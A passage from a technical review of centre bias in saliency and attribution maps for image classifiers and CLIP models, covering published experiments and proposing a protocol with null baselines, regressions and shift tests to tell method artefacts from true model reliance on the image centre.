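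Pan and colleagues report that changing the weight of the bonus from 0 to 0.5 did not affect the pattern across fields of view. This is compatible with the calculation, because the classifiers can keep the same order even if they all score below zero. Pan and colleagues' evidence for a best field of view is also limited because they mostly trained only once per setting. On these figures, even the most human-like classifier was probably worse at predicting where people looked, on average over the four metrics, than a scanpath that never left the centre.

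## Is a centred map an error of the method or a true report of the model?

Suppose the attribution maps for a thousand photographs are almost all brightest in the middle, and a centred Gaussian locates the labelled objects as well as the maps do. The objects may be in the middle, in which case an accurate map has to be bright there. The attribution method may add brightness to the middle regardless of what the model uses. Or the model may depend more on the middle of its input than on the edges, and then a centred map describes it correctly.

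The remedy for a centred map depends on its cause. Researchers would need to change the test photographs if the objects in them are centred, or the attribution method if it is at fault. But if the model neglects the edges of images, it could miss a pedestrian at the side of the road, and changing the attribution method would not fix that.

### Centred objects

There is good evidence that the main objects in photographs tend to be near the centre. *On the Distribution of Salient Objects in Web Images* used hand-drawn outlines of the main objects in 1,000 photographs. On average, the objects lay 50.2 percent of the way along both the width and the height of the image, with a standard deviation of about 15 percent in each direction. These figures probably overstate the centring of photographs in general, because the collection includes only pictures with a distinct main object and so leaves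 out landscapes and cluttered rooms.

The datasets used to train and test classifiers have the same pattern. *Mitigating the Bias of Centered Objects in Common Datasets* plotted the positions of objects in COCO and found few near the edges. *Corner Cases* (Fatima, Jung and Keuper, 2025) found that objects rarely appear in the corners of ImageNet images and that their bounding boxes cover about half the image on average. A box that covers more than half of an image must be more than half as wide and more than half as high as the image, so it must contain the centre.

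### A model that depends on the middle

Some tasks require a model to give more weight to the centre of the image. In SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, the task is to classify the central digit and ignore its neighbours. A model that treated all positions alike couldn't distinguish the target digit from the others, so a faithful map of a good model has to be centred.

Bruintjes and van Gemert (2025), in *Learning to Adapt to Position Bias in Vision Transformer Classifiers*, measured how much vision transformers rely on position. Bruintjes and van Gemert shuffled the position embeddings (the inputs that identify where each patch belongs) and used SHAP, an established attribution technique, to divide responsibility for the output between the embeddings and the image:

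Position-SHAP = φ_P / (φ_P + φ_I)

Here φ_P is the contribution of the position embeddings and φ_I that of the image. The share was high for SVHN and low for satellite photographs, in which a river or a road can be anywhere. Three collections of ordinary photographs fell in between. Removing the embeddings reduced accuracy most on SVHN and improved it on the satellite photographs. Transformers therefore learn to use position when it is useful for the training data. The measure doesn't show that they favour the centre, since a model might also use position to learn that the sky is at the top.

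Convolutional networks can accidentally learn to depend on the middle of the image. *Mitigating the Bias of Centered Objects in Common Datasets* placed handwritten digits on photographic backgrounds and trained U-Nets, which label every pixel, to find and name the digits. Some networks were trained only on digits in the central 30 percent of the image's width and height. Their average loss (a measure of error) was 0.0004 for digits in that region and 7.0 for digits near the edges, although every digit lay fully inside the image. Networks trained only on digits near the edges had losses below 0.001 in both places.

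The large failure required zero padding as well as centred training objects. When networks trained on central digits used wrap-around padding instead, their loss was about 0.0006 in the middle and 0.0016 at the very edge.

The paper also compared each network's gradient map for a central digit with its maps for shifted copies. In the networks trained on central digits with zero padding, the maps changed sharply when the digit came near the edge, where the loss also rose. The large changes disappeared with wrap-around padding. The evidence is a few example plots, but it fits the idea that the maps changed because the model's behaviour changed.

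### How much accuracy do classifiers lose near the edge?

For ImageNet, the same paper used ten photographs from each of ten classes, each shifted by hand until the object was at the border. Pixels shifted off one side reappeared on the opposite side. The table shows accuracy in percent, first on the original test set and then on the 100 shifted photographs.

| Network | Usual training | Training on randomly shifted images | Wrap-around padding |
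|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 70.8 / 7 | 66.4 / 62 | 70.6 / 66 |
| ResNet-50 | 72.1 / 5 | 66.8 / 61 | 71.8 / 65 |
| DenseNet-121 | 75.1 / 3 | 69.3 / 66 | 74.2 / 68 |

A hundred photographs are few, but chance can't explain a loss of more than 60 points. Both remedies seem to work, and wrap-around padding does less harm on ordinary photographs. However, the test favours wrap-around padding. For convolutions with this padding, a shifted photograph is nearly equivalent to the original. If the network then averages over all positions, as ResNet-50 does, its answer should hardly change. The result therefore doesn't show how well such a network would recognise a dog photographed at the edge of the frame. The U-Net experiment is better evidence on this point because its images did not wrap around.

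Fatima and colleagues found much smaller losses. They cut the objects out of ImageNet photographs, filled the holes with generated background, and pasted each object back at a fixed size, either in the middle or in the top right corner. For objects 56 pixels wide in a 224-pixel image, moving the object to the corner lowered ResNet-50's accuracy from 45.8 to 36.7 percent. At 112 pixels, accuracy fell only from 72.4 to 70.2 percent. Halving the width of a centred object lowered accuracy by 26.6 points, far more than moving it did at either size.

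These experiments differ in their photographs, in how they move objects and in how their networks were trained, so it's hard to say why one loss is 67 points and the other 9 at most. Both show that object size matters. *Mitigating the Bias of Centered Objects in Common Datasets* reports that shifting COCO photographs reduced an object detector's average precision from 33.6 to 15.6 percent, but did not reduce it for objects that covered more than a quarter of the image. The results of Fatima and colleagues suggest that a standard classifier depends only weakly on the middle of the image when the object is large, in which case this dependence would be a poor explanation for a strongly centred map.

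### Centre bias in CLIP

*Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?* tested 17 models of the CLIP family. Its first dataset comes from What'sUp, a set of photographs that show a small object on, under or beside a table or chair. For each photograph, the model chose among four captions, which named the small object, the furniture, both, or something else, and the caption naming both was always correct. The paper counted the 105 photographs with the object on the furniture as central and the other 313 as off-centre, and defined centre bias as the difference in accuracy between the two groups.

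All 17 models did worse off-centre, by 17.5 to 56.0 percentage points. Eight scored below 25 percent there, so picking a caption at random would have scored higher. In one example, a model shown a pot at the side of a chair selected the caption that named only the chair.

The two groups of photographs also differ in the object's size and surroundings. A second dataset, GRID, controls for both. Each GRID image has one small picture on a textured background, either in the central cell of a seven-by-seven grid or in the outer ring. The table shows accuracy in percent for four models, with the smallest GRID objects.

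| Model | What'sUp, centre | What'sUp, off-centre | Gap | GRID, centre | GRID, off-centre | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-B/32 | 62.9 | 31.9 | 31.0 | 19.1 | 15.7 | 3.4 |
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | 94.2 | 76.7 | 17.5 | 30.5 | 26.0 | 4.5 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | 65.7 | 10.5 | 55.2 | 17.2 | 15.1 | 2.1 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | 87.6 | 46.0 | 41.6 | 35.2 | 31.4 | 3.8 |

The average gap shrinks from 36.3 points to 3.5. Low accuracy on GRID leaves less room for a gap, and its single object has no other object in the middle to compete with. Even so, position alone probably accounts for only part of the difference on What'sUp. Fatima and colleagues measured a similarly modest effect when they moved the object to the corner of its original background. A CLIP model with further training on ImageNet lost 0.9 to 5.4 points.

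*Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?* traces the bias to the model's last step. Many CLIP models have a class token, an extra element that gathers information from all the patches into a summary of the image. In the paper's examples, other parts of the network still attended to a bottle near the edge, but the class token attended mostly to the table in the middle. The table was also the largest object, so these examples don't show whether the class token's attention depended on position or content.

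The paper tests two remedies that need no retraining. In visual prompting, a separate detector finds the objects and a program draws red boxes around them. Averaged over the 17 models, this raised off-centre accuracy by 7.7 points and reduced the gap from 37.1 to 22.4 points. But almost half of that reduction came from a 6.9-point drop in accuracy on central objects. On GRID, the boxes lowered accuracy and widened the gap.

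The other remedy, attention redistribution, stops the class token from attending to itself in the last layer. If aⱼ is its attention to patch j, the new value is

a′ⱼ = aⱼ / Σₖ aₖ

where the sum runs over the patches only. Across the four models in the table, off-centre accuracy on What'sUp rose by 8.9 points and central accuracy by 4.6, so the gap narrowed only from 36.3 to 32.0. The formula helps to explain why. If a central patch had three times as much attention as an edge patch before the change, it still has three times as much afterwards. The method makes the model use its patches more, but it doesn't move attention from the middle to the edges.

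### Does CLIP contradict the result for transformers?

Most of these CLIP models are vision transformers, and *When Random Saliency Looks Trained* reports that centred attribution maps are largely absent from vision transformers. The findings are compatible because that paper is about a bias built into convolutional architectures, whereas the CLIP study measured the accuracy of trained models. Those models could have learned to favour the middle from photographs whose captions mostly describe the central object.

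Bruintjes and van Gemert provide some support for this explanation. They found that ImageNet training makes a transformer clearly dependent on position, and that using a class token increases this dependence on some datasets. The results would conflict only if a trained CLIP model's attribution maps showed no centre bias on pictures where its answers depend on position, in which case the maps would be missing that dependence.

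### Maps of regions the model can't use

A model that cannot use part of the image makes it easier to show that an attribution method is at fault. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) built such a model by modifying VGG16 in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*. VGG16's last convolutional layer produces feature maps of 14 by 14 cells, and a dense layer then gives each cell its own weights. They fixed the weights for the bottom nine rows at zero and trained the rest of the network on ImageNet.

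The cells in the top five rows still draw on pixels some way below them, so the blocked region of the photograph is smaller than the area nine rows cover. It is a strip 54 pixels high at the bottom, or 24 percent of the image, and nothing in it could affect the network's answers. The network still classified 66.5 percent of the test photographs correctly, compared with 71.5 percent without the block.

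The test images contained two objects of the same class, one in the visible part and one in the blocked strip. STACK-MIX combines two ImageNet photographs, and STACK-GEN uses generated pictures. The score compares the blocked strip with the whole map:

μ = 100 × ‖map in the strip‖ / ‖whole map‖

The bars stand for the square root of the sum of squared values. The next table gives results from *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls (Extended Abstract)*, by Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau. The first row is a calculation for comparison.

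| Map | STACK-MIX | STACK-GEN |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform map | 49.1 | 49.1 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| Score-CAM | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| EigenCAM | 51.7 | 55.8 |
| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |

A correct map would score 0. Grad-CAM scores a bit less than half as much as a uniform map, and EigenCAM scores higher than one.

Grad-CAM can highlight cells that the network ignores because it uses a single weight for each feature map. Suppose a feature map has two cells, both with an activation of 4. The class score has a derivative of 0.5 with respect to the top cell and 0 with respect to the bottom cell, which the network ignores. Grad-CAM averages the derivatives to get a weight of 0.25, so both cells get a value of 1. HiResCAM multiplies each activation by its own derivative, so the top cell gets 2 and the bottom cell gets 0.

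Taimeskhanov and colleagues also proved that the error is to be expected in a simple network with random weights, one convolutional layer and a linear output that ignores the lower half of the feature maps. With V filters, where V is more than 20, the expected Grad-CAM value at any location is at least

c · (V − 20)/√V · ‖m‖

Here m is the patch of pixels beneath that location and c is a positive constant. The bound is higher for brighter patches and doesn't depend on whether the network can use them.

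This error could hide a centre bias, though it is not one itself. If the dense layer relied mostly on the central cells, Grad-CAM would replace their large derivatives and the small ones near the edges with the same average. The map would then show less reliance on the centre than the model has. This error can't occur at the last feature maps of ResNet-50 and similar networks, where global average pooling already makes the derivative the same at every cell.

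### Impossible attributions in a grid

Rao and colleagues used a similar idea to test a wider range of methods. In their Grid Pointing Game, the network receives a two-by-two grid of photographs as input, each of which it had classified with at least 99 percent confidence. A map's score is the share of its positive attribution that falls in the cell with the chosen class. A uniform map scores 25 percent, and so does a Gaussian at the centre of the grid, because the four cells meet there. This makes the game a good control for position.

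A low score doesn't prove an error, though. If two cells show different breeds of dog, the network may use features of both dogs as evidence for one breed, and a faithful map would then highlight both cells.

Rao and colleagues removed this ambiguity with a test called DiFull. They passed each photograph through the convolutional layers separately and gave each cell its own output. The output for the top left cell could depend only on the top left photograph, so any attribution elsewhere was an error. They also put the same class in the top left and bottom right cells, to catch methods that highlight every instance of a class whether or not the output depends on it.

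Grad-CAM highlighted both cells, again because it averages the derivatives. The plain gradient was nearly perfect at the pixels, since the derivative with respect to a disconnected pixel is zero. But in the Grid Pointing Game, its attribution was almost as likely to fall outside the right cell as inside it. A method can therefore avoid attributing anything to disconnected pixels and still locate the evidence for a class poorly.

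DiFull wouldn't detect a centre bias within each cell. Each photograph passes through the network with its own borders, so the fading caused by zero padding could produce a bright spot in the middle of each of the four cells. The score would still be perfect because it counts only the total attribution in the cell.

A centred gradient map of an untrained network can be a correct description of that network. Border pixels may have smaller gradients because fewer paths lead from them to the output. In a linear network, the effect of changing a pixel on the score is exactly the change multiplied by the gradient, so changing such a border pixel affects the score less than the same change to a central pixel. In a nonlinear network, the gradient describes only the effect of very small changes, so it may be misleading for larger ones, such as removing an object.

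Blurring could provide a clearer example of a centre bias caused only by the method. Rao and colleagues found that Gaussian smoothing, with kernels up to 257 pixels wide on 448 by 448 images, greatly improved how well integrated gradients maps located the right cell. If the software treats everything outside the map as zero, such a blur makes a flat map about half as bright at the edges as in the centre, and a quarter as bright in the corners. The model does not cause this dimming, and handling the border differently would prevent it.

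### Moving the object, changing the padding and covering the middle

No single observation distinguishes all the explanations, but they predict different results when someone changes the image or the network. The photographs used for the last row of the table should have their object away from the middle.

| Change | The objects are central | The method adds a central profile | The model depends on the middle |
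|---|---|---|---|
| Move the object to the edge | The map follows the object, and the class score hardly changes | Part of the map stays in the middle, but the class score hardly changes | The class score falls, and the object receives less attribution |
| Retrain with other padding | Little change | The map may change, but accuracy near the edge does not | If padding was a cause, accuracy near the edge changes along with the map |
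| Cover an empty middle | Little change | Little change in the class score, although the map was bright there | The class score changes more than when the same patch covers an empty area near the edge |

The explanations can also be true together, so the results may be mixed. Every row needs the class score because a map that stays in the middle could reflect either the method or the model. For example, the corner-shift benchmark in *When Random Saliency Looks Trained* would be easier to interpret alongside the change in the model's score for each shifted object.

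*AIM* comes close to the test in the first row. This bird classifier uses masks to set parts of its feature maps to zero before the final decision, so no separate attribution method can add a central profile to the masks. However, the masks do not show exactly which pixels the model used, because each remaining feature also contains information from its surroundings.

In the paper's examples of off-centre crops, the masks followed the part of the bird still in view, which is evidence against the masks being fixed at the centre. The paper reports no localisation score for these crops, although outlines of the birds were available.

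Accuracy fell on the shifted crops for every version of the model. A standard ConvNeXt-tiny network went from 87.9 to 77.0 percent, and the versions with masks fell by about 9 points to between 79.1 and 79.3 percent. The networks may depend on the middle of the image, but the shifted crops also cut off parts of many birds. One could separate the two causes by removing the same parts and leaving the rest of the bird in the middle. If accuracy fell just as far, position would not be the reason.

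### Beating or failing to beat the centre

A map that beats a centre baseline probably depends on image content, but it isn't necessarily faithful to the model. For the blocked VGG16 network, a Grad-CAM map that highlights the bottom dog in a STACK-MIX image would beat a centred blob if the test counted that dog as the target, even though that part of the image can't affect the network's output. A map could also beat the blob by following whatever stands out in the image, as Clark and colleagues argue that maps tend to do.

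Failing to beat the baseline is just as ambiguous. On SVHN, the labelled digit is always in the middle, so even a perfect map could do little better than a well-fitted centred blob. Another map might get the same score only because it is blurred and has dark borders. An engineer can't tell from the score alone whether to change the photographs, the attribution method or the model.

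## How can the test be run on a given model?

Suppose an engineer has a trained ResNet-50 and wants to know whether its Grad-CAM maps reflect the content of photographs or only position. No standard protocol exists for this, but the engineer could combine three tests based on eye-tracking methods. The engineer would measure how much the maps of different photographs have in common, compare each map with a target such as an object's outline, and move the content to see whether the map moves with it. Researchers have mostly used these methods separately, so the combined procedure is a proposal.

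### Settings to fix in advance

The engineer first records the model, its image preprocessing, the attribution method, the layer and the class to explain. If the method is integrated gradients, the engineer also records the reference input.

How to treat the sign of the attribution depends on the target the map is compared with. An object mask marks only where the object is, so positive attribution naturally suits it. Covering part of an image can lower or raise the class score, so signed attribution better suits a measured occlusion effect. Absolute values measure how strongly a region matters, whether it counts for or against the class.

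Smoothing needs a fixed width and a rule for the border. Blurring with zeros outside the map lowers the values near its edges, and dividing the result by an equally blurred map of ones removes this effect.

Trying many settings makes a significant result likely by chance. Three treatments of sign, four amounts of blur and five layers give 60 versions of a test. If the versions were independent and the maps had no real advantage, there would be a 95 percent chance that at least one version looked significant at the 5 percent level. The versions overlap, which lowers this chance, but the engineer should still choose the settings on one set of images and run the test on another.

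### Null baselines, from easy to hard

| Null baseline | How to make it | What beating it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Give every location the same value | The map is related to the target, perhaps only through position |
| Fixed Gaussian | Fit its width to targets in other images | The map locates the target better than a centred blob does |
| Mean map | Average the method's maps over other images | The map of this image adds something to the method's usual pattern |
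| Mean map within a class | Average over other images of the same class | The map adds something to the typical layout for that class |
| Random weights | Compute maps of the same image from several untrained networks | Training adds something to the effects of architecture and image structure |
| Noise inputs | Average the model's maps of random images | The map adds something to a pattern that appears without any subject |

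The order is approximate, because the strictest null depends on the data. Centre bias also differs between datasets, as Kümmerer and colleagues found for gaze, so a Gaussian fitted to one dataset may be too easy to beat on another.

In *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022) compared 14 attribution methods with a map of uniform random noise on eight datasets. For small, simple images, most methods beat the noise on nearly every metric. They mention that an edge detector could replace the noise as a baseline. A centred Gaussian could too, and without one their results don't show which methods would beat a map based only on position.

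The mean map within a class accounts for where that class's features usually appear. If photographs of giraffes usually show the head near the top, a map for "giraffe" could beat the overall mean map by being bright at the top, without locating the head in that photograph. With only ten photographs of a class, the average of the other nine is noisy and therefore easier to beat. Mixing it with the overall mean map would make it less noisy.

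Random weights can be a surprisingly hard null baseline to beat. *ConwayNet* (2026) compares the average gradient per pixel on an object with the average off it. In standard networks, the gradient was about 12 times as large on the object before training and only about 3 times as large afterwards. The trained network's maps would pass a comparison with a uniform map, even though random weights did better. In the paper's networks with lateral inhibition, however, where neighbouring units suppress each other, training sharpened the maps.

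### How much do the maps have in common?

The first test needs no target. The engineer subtracts each map's spatial mean, so that dₙ(x) is the deviation of map n at position x, and averages these deviations over N images to get d̄(x). The total squared variation then splits into two parts:

Σₙ Σₓ dₙ(x)² = N Σₓ d̄(x)² + Σₙ Σₓ (dₙ(x) − d̄(x))²

The first term on the right is the part that all images share, and the second is the remainder. Two maps with five positions are enough to show the calculation:

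| | Values | Deviations from the mean of 0.2 | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map 1 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 | −0.1, 0, 0.2, 0, −0.1 | 0.06 |
| Map 2 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.4, 0.3, 0.1 | −0.1, −0.1, 0.2, 0.1, −0.1 | 0.08 |
| Mean map | 0.1, 0.15, 0.4, 0.25, 0.1 | −0.1, −0.05, 0.2, 0.05, −0.1 | 0.065 |

The total variation is 0.06 + 0.08 = 0.14. The mean map accounts for 2 × 0.065 = 0.13 of it, or 93 percent.

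This share is too high because the mean map contains the maps it is supposed to predict. If ρ is the share that the maps would have in common over an unlimited number of images, the expected result for N maps with equal variation is roughly

ρ + (1 − ρ) / N

Two unrelated maps would therefore appear to share half their variation. Predicting each map in the example only from the other gives a squared error of 0.02 per map, or 0.04 in total, so the shared variation falls to 1 − 0.04/0.14 = 71 percent. That figure is probably too low, because a single map is a poor estimate of the mean.

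The engineer should always compute the mean map from held-out images, because including a map in its own average can add 10 percentage points when there are only ten images of one class. With 1,000 images, it adds at most 0.1 points. Frames from the same video should be on the same side of the split, since they share content as well as position.

In practice, the engineer should also rescale every map to the same spread, or a few high-contrast maps will dominate the total. The shared part is then the average correlation between maps of different images. More blur usually raises this average, so it is worth reporting for several amounts of blur.

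A high share may come from photographs whose subjects are centred. The remainder may not be a response to meaningful content either, since much of the speckle in a gradient map also differs between images. To estimate how much of the remainder is stable, the engineer can add faint noise to each photograph and compute its map again. The parts that change are unlikely to be a response to the photograph's subject.

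### Does the map predict the target better than position does?

To test attribution maps against an object mask, the engineer converts each map to probabilities and computes its average information gain over the centre-bias null across the pixels in the mask. The conversion should be fitted on other images and should not add a centre bias of its own.

An object mask can't show whether the model used the object. *ConwayNet* examines a multilayer perceptron whose gradient maps favoured the object, but adding noise to the background reduced accuracy to 79.8 percent, while adding noise to the same number of object pixels reduced it only to 85.3 percent. A better target for this purpose is the measured effect of occlusion, which the engineer finds by covering one region at a time and recording how much the class score changes.

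Gevaert and colleagues use a related test that removes several regions at once. They divide the image into about 100 segments, remove 100 random sets of them, and correlate each set's total attribution with the resulting fall in the class score. To turn this into a test of position, the engineer would compute the same correlation for the centre-bias null and compare the two.

The best null for this target is the average occlusion effect in other images. If the model depends on the middle of its input, covering the middle will usually lower the score, whatever the photograph shows. The effect also depends on what fills the covered area, so a result that holds for only one filling is weak evidence. In one of the ImageNet comparisons by Gevaert and colleagues, which reveals the most important pixels first, scores with a constant filling had a rank correlation of 0.89 with scores for a blurred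 filling, but only 0.54 with scores for random noise.

### Position and attribution in one model

The mixed regression that researchers use for gaze can be adapted to attribution maps. The engineer divides each image into a grid of cells and fits

log(pₙᵢ / (1 − pₙᵢ)) = aₙ + (b + bₙ) Aₙᵢ + (c + cₙ) Cᵢ

Here pₙᵢ is the probability that the object covers cell i of image n, Aₙᵢ is the cell's average attribution, and Cᵢ is its distance from the centre. The coefficients b and c are averages over images, while aₙ, bₙ and cₙ vary between images. If b is positive, the object is more likely to cover cells with more attribution than other cells at the same distance from the centre.

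In *How Well Can Saliency Models Predict Fixation Selection in Scenes*, Nuthmann, Einhäuser and Schütz (2017) divided 150 photographs into 8-by-6 grids and used the method to predict which cells 42 people looked at. The table shows the coefficients per standard deviation for three gaze saliency models. IKN98 is an implementation of the 1998 model by Itti and colleagues.

| Model | Correlation with distance from centre | Saliency alone | Saliency, with distance included | Distance |
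|---|---|---|---|---|
| IKN98 | −0.43 to −0.50 | 0.68 | 0.40 | −0.59 |
| AWS | −0.27 to −0.37 | 0.87 | 0.72 | −0.56 |
| GBVS | −0.78 to −0.86 | 0.87 | 0.70 | −0.23 |

All three models helped predict where viewers looked after accounting for position. For AWS, an increase of one standard deviation in saliency doubled the odds that a viewer looked at a cell, with distance from the centre held constant.

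GBVS has nearly the same coefficient as AWS, but the two coefficients are hard to compare. Most of the variation in a GBVS map follows distance from the centre, so the map's values rarely increase by a full standard deviation at a fixed distance. If the correlations in the table are treated as ordinary linear ones, the coefficient per standard deviation of the part unrelated to distance is about 0.4 for GBVS and 0.7 for AWS. An attribution map with a strong centre bias could look too good for the same reason. One can avoid this problem by reporting how much the map improves prediction on held-out images over a regression on position alone.

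The choice of distance measure also matters, because attribution can get credit for a positional pattern that a badly fitting measure doesn't capture. Of the seven measures that Nuthmann and colleagues tried, the best gave more weight to vertical distances than to horizontal ones, and the worst was a round Gaussian.

They also warn that a regression that ignores differences between images produces too many false positives. The AWS coefficient had a standard deviation of 0.43 across photographs, so about one photograph in 20 would have a negative coefficient if the values were normally distributed.

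Hayes and Henderson (2021), in *Deep saliency models learn low-, mid-, and high-level features*, included an interaction between saliency and closeness to the centre in their regression. For two of their three gaze models, saliency predicted gaze slightly less well near the centre. The same term could reveal an attribution map that is informative in the middle but useless near the edges. The regression let the overall fixation rate vary between scenes, but not the effect of saliency, so its confidence intervals may be too narrow.

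The units can also be whole objects. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026) removes objects from pictures and examines how the effect on a model's description depends on each object's size, closeness to the centre and low-level saliency, and on whether it is a person. Size matters because large objects are more likely to cover the centre, and removing them also changes more of the picture. The paper measures low-level saliency with GBVS, which has a centre bias of its own, so that predictor partly overlaps with closeness to the centre.

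### Does the map follow the content?

In the third test, the engineer moves the content within the frame and computes a new map. The engineer compares this map with the original, first in place and then after shifting it back by the distance the content moved. The maps match better in place if they show a fixed positional pattern, and better after the shift if they follow the content. The engineer also reports the class score.

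In *COSE*, Daroya, Sun and Maji (2023) built a general metric on this idea. They flip, rotate or shift an image, or change its colours, contrast or sharpness. If the prediction stays the same, the map should too, once any movement has been undone, and if the prediction changes, the map should change. They measure similarity with SSIM and combine the scores for the two requirements in a harmonic mean.

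A round blob fixed at the centre would do very well on the first requirement, because it looks the same after a flip or a rotation about the centre and doesn't change with colour. Only shifts would show that it doesn't follow the image. The blob would fail the second requirement, since it hardly changes when the prediction does, but a map that is mostly a fixed blob could still get a respectable combined score. Anyone using this metric to look for centre bias should therefore report the results for shifts separately.

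The shift must also be large compared with the blur in the map. Two identical Gaussian blobs with a standard deviation of 40 pixels have a cosine similarity of 0.96 when they are 16 pixels apart, so the two comparisons would give almost the same result. At 80 pixels apart, the similarity is 0.37. For a ResNet-50 with 224 by 224 pixel inputs, each cell of the Grad-CAM grid is 32 pixels wide, so a 16-pixel shift is only half a cell.

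### Smooth maps and speckled maps

A null that is much smoother or rougher than the attribution map can make the comparison meaningless. *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods* (2022) includes a centred Gaussian and random noise in its tests on Imagenette, a set of photographs from ten ImageNet classes. In the insertion test, a program starts with a grey image and reveals the photograph's pixels in order of attribution. The score is the classifier's average probability for the class. In the deletion test, the program removes the pixels in the same order, so a lower score is better. The last column uses crops from the corners of the photographs.

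| Map | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion | Insertion, corner crops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Centred Gaussian | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Gradient × input | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| The paper's learned masks | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.64 |

The Gaussian matches the learned masks on insertion and easily beats gradient × input. On deletion it is the worst of the four, and random noise beats the learned masks. Smoothness could explain this reversal. A connected patch of a photograph is easier to recognise than the same number of scattered pixels, which helps the Gaussian on insertion. Noise has an advantage on deletion because removing scattered pixels damages the whole picture at once.

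The paper attributes the Gaussian's success to centred objects, because its scores were lower on the corner crops. But the insertion score of random noise fell almost as far, so the Gaussian's lead over noise only shrank from 0.29 to 0.27. The crops are also not very far off-centre. Each is a 180 by 180 pixel corner of a 256 by 256 image, so the middle of the original image is 29 or 71 percent of the way across the crop, where a wide Gaussian still covers it. A third measure supports the paper's explanation better, since the Gaussian went from one of the best scores to the worst.

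A fair null is as smooth as the attribution map. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) generates random noise at the resolution of the layer that the attribution method uses, then enlarges it to image size. On the deletion test, maps from a fully randomised ResNet-34 did slightly better than this noise, which suggests that the architecture has some effect even without training.

The engineer can also score each photograph's target against the same method's maps of other photographs, one at a time, a control that Peacock and colleagues used for gaze. Unlike the mean map, these mismatched maps aren't smoothed by averaging.

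To break ties, such as those between the exact zeros in a Grad-CAM map, Jia and Bruce propose smoothing the map instead of adding random noise, because noise may change the order of the map's values.

### Cropped images and central objects

Classifiers often receive a cropped photograph. The usual procedure for ImageNet resizes the image to 256 by 256 pixels and keeps the central 224 by 224, which discards the outer 23 percent of the area. The engineer needs to crop the object masks in the same way and fit the null to the cropped images. A Gaussian whose width was set as a share of the full frame would be too narrow if the same share were applied to the crop, because the objects are spread over a larger share of the smaller frame.

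If nearly every object covers the centre of its image, no map can beat the null by much, and the test has little power. Using a subset of images with off-centre objects helps. *Salient Object Detection* (2015), a benchmark of models that outline the main object in a picture, selects 1,000 images with little or no centre bias for this purpose. The engineer should choose such images by the object's position, before looking at the maps.

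A centred Gaussian is a poor null for this subset because the images were chosen for their off-centre objects. It would miss most of those objects, so even a weak attribution map would beat it. The null should instead be a map of object positions averaged over other off-centre images, which may form a ring around the middle.

### Images as the unit of analysis

A Grad-CAM map from ResNet-50 has 49 cells, but after enlargement it has 50,176 pixels. If the engineer treated the pixels as independent, a correlation of 0.01 would count as significant at the 5 percent level. With 49 independent values, the correlation would have to be about 0.28 to be significant. The cells are not independent either, since neighbouring cells often show the same object.

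The number of images determines how much evidence there is. For each image, the engineer subtracts the null's score from the map's score, which gives one difference per image. Hayes and Henderson did this for 40 scenes in their 2020 gaze study. To estimate the uncertainty, the engineer can use a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws a sample of the same size from the images, with replacement, and averages its differences. The middle 95 percent of several thousand such averages forms a confidence interval.

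If the map gains 0.15 bits on average across 200 images and the differences have a standard deviation of 1 bit, the interval runs from about 0.01 to 0.29 bits. The map probably beats the null, but its lead could be negligible. When several images come from the same video or patient, the bootstrap should resample whole videos or patients.

A map can beat the centre baseline on average and still do worse on many images. *DeepGaze II* (2016) plots the information gain of several gaze saliency models image by image, and three of them predicted gaze worse than the centre baseline on some images. Reporting the share of images on which the map beats the baseline is therefore useful. Gevaert and colleagues report a similar share when they compare two attribution methods.

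### Planted evidence

A map may fail to beat the null because it contains no information about the target, or because the test is too insensitive to detect it. A positive control helps distinguish these cases. The engineer plants evidence at a known position and checks whether the test detects it.

Gevaert and colleagues add an adversarial patch, a small pattern designed to change the classifier's answer, to an image and measure how well the pixels with the highest attribution overlap with it. Grad-CAM did much better than most other methods. They suggest that some methods do well on some metrics and not others because the methods differ in granularity. In a coarse map like Grad-CAM's, the pixels with the highest attribution tend to form a connected region, as the patch does.

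For a test of centre bias, the patch should appear equally often in every part of the image, including the corners. If the patch changes the classifier's answer equally well in the middle and near the edges, but an attribution method finds it only in the middle, the method is probably at fault.

An equally easy negative control is to run a centred Gaussian through the whole procedure as if it were an attribution map. If the Gaussian appears to beat a null that depends only on position, the null fits badly or the analysis contains an error.

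### A positional null that was not rejected

In *CREG*, Tan, Feng and Du (2026) tested whether the attribution maps of vision-language models reflect the spatial relation in a question, such as where a cup is relative to a bottle. They centred a compass with eight sectors on the reference object (the bottle) and added up the attribution in each sector, giving less weight to distant areas. The error is the angle between the strongest sector and the true direction of the target (the cup). Random maps have an error of about 90 degrees.

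If a map reflects the relation between the objects, the compass should work best when placed on the bottle. To test this, Tan and colleagues moved the compass to random points and to points in the background, and measured the error again. The table shows the average error in degrees on two sets of photographs.

| Centre of the compass | COCO-Pairs | VG-Spatial |
|---|---|---|
| Reference object | 58.1 | 54.4 |
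| Random point | 54.0 | 50.4 |
| Point in the background | 49.0 | 49.6 |

The error was largest at the reference object. One-sided tests on the maps gave no evidence that the true centre had an advantage (all p ≥ 0.93).

This does not mean the maps ignore the image, because all the errors are well below 90 degrees. Tan and colleagues point out that a map that highlights the target could produce the same pattern, since a compass anywhere else would still point towards the cup. A map that is bright in the middle might also produce it, if the target is often there. The study includes random maps and a map that fills the target's box, but no centre map, so it can't separate these explanations.

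In another test, they varied the position of the reference object and kept the target the same. The direction between the objects explained 1.3 percent of the variation in the compass readings, and location explained 6.9 percent. Differences between images explained most of the rest.

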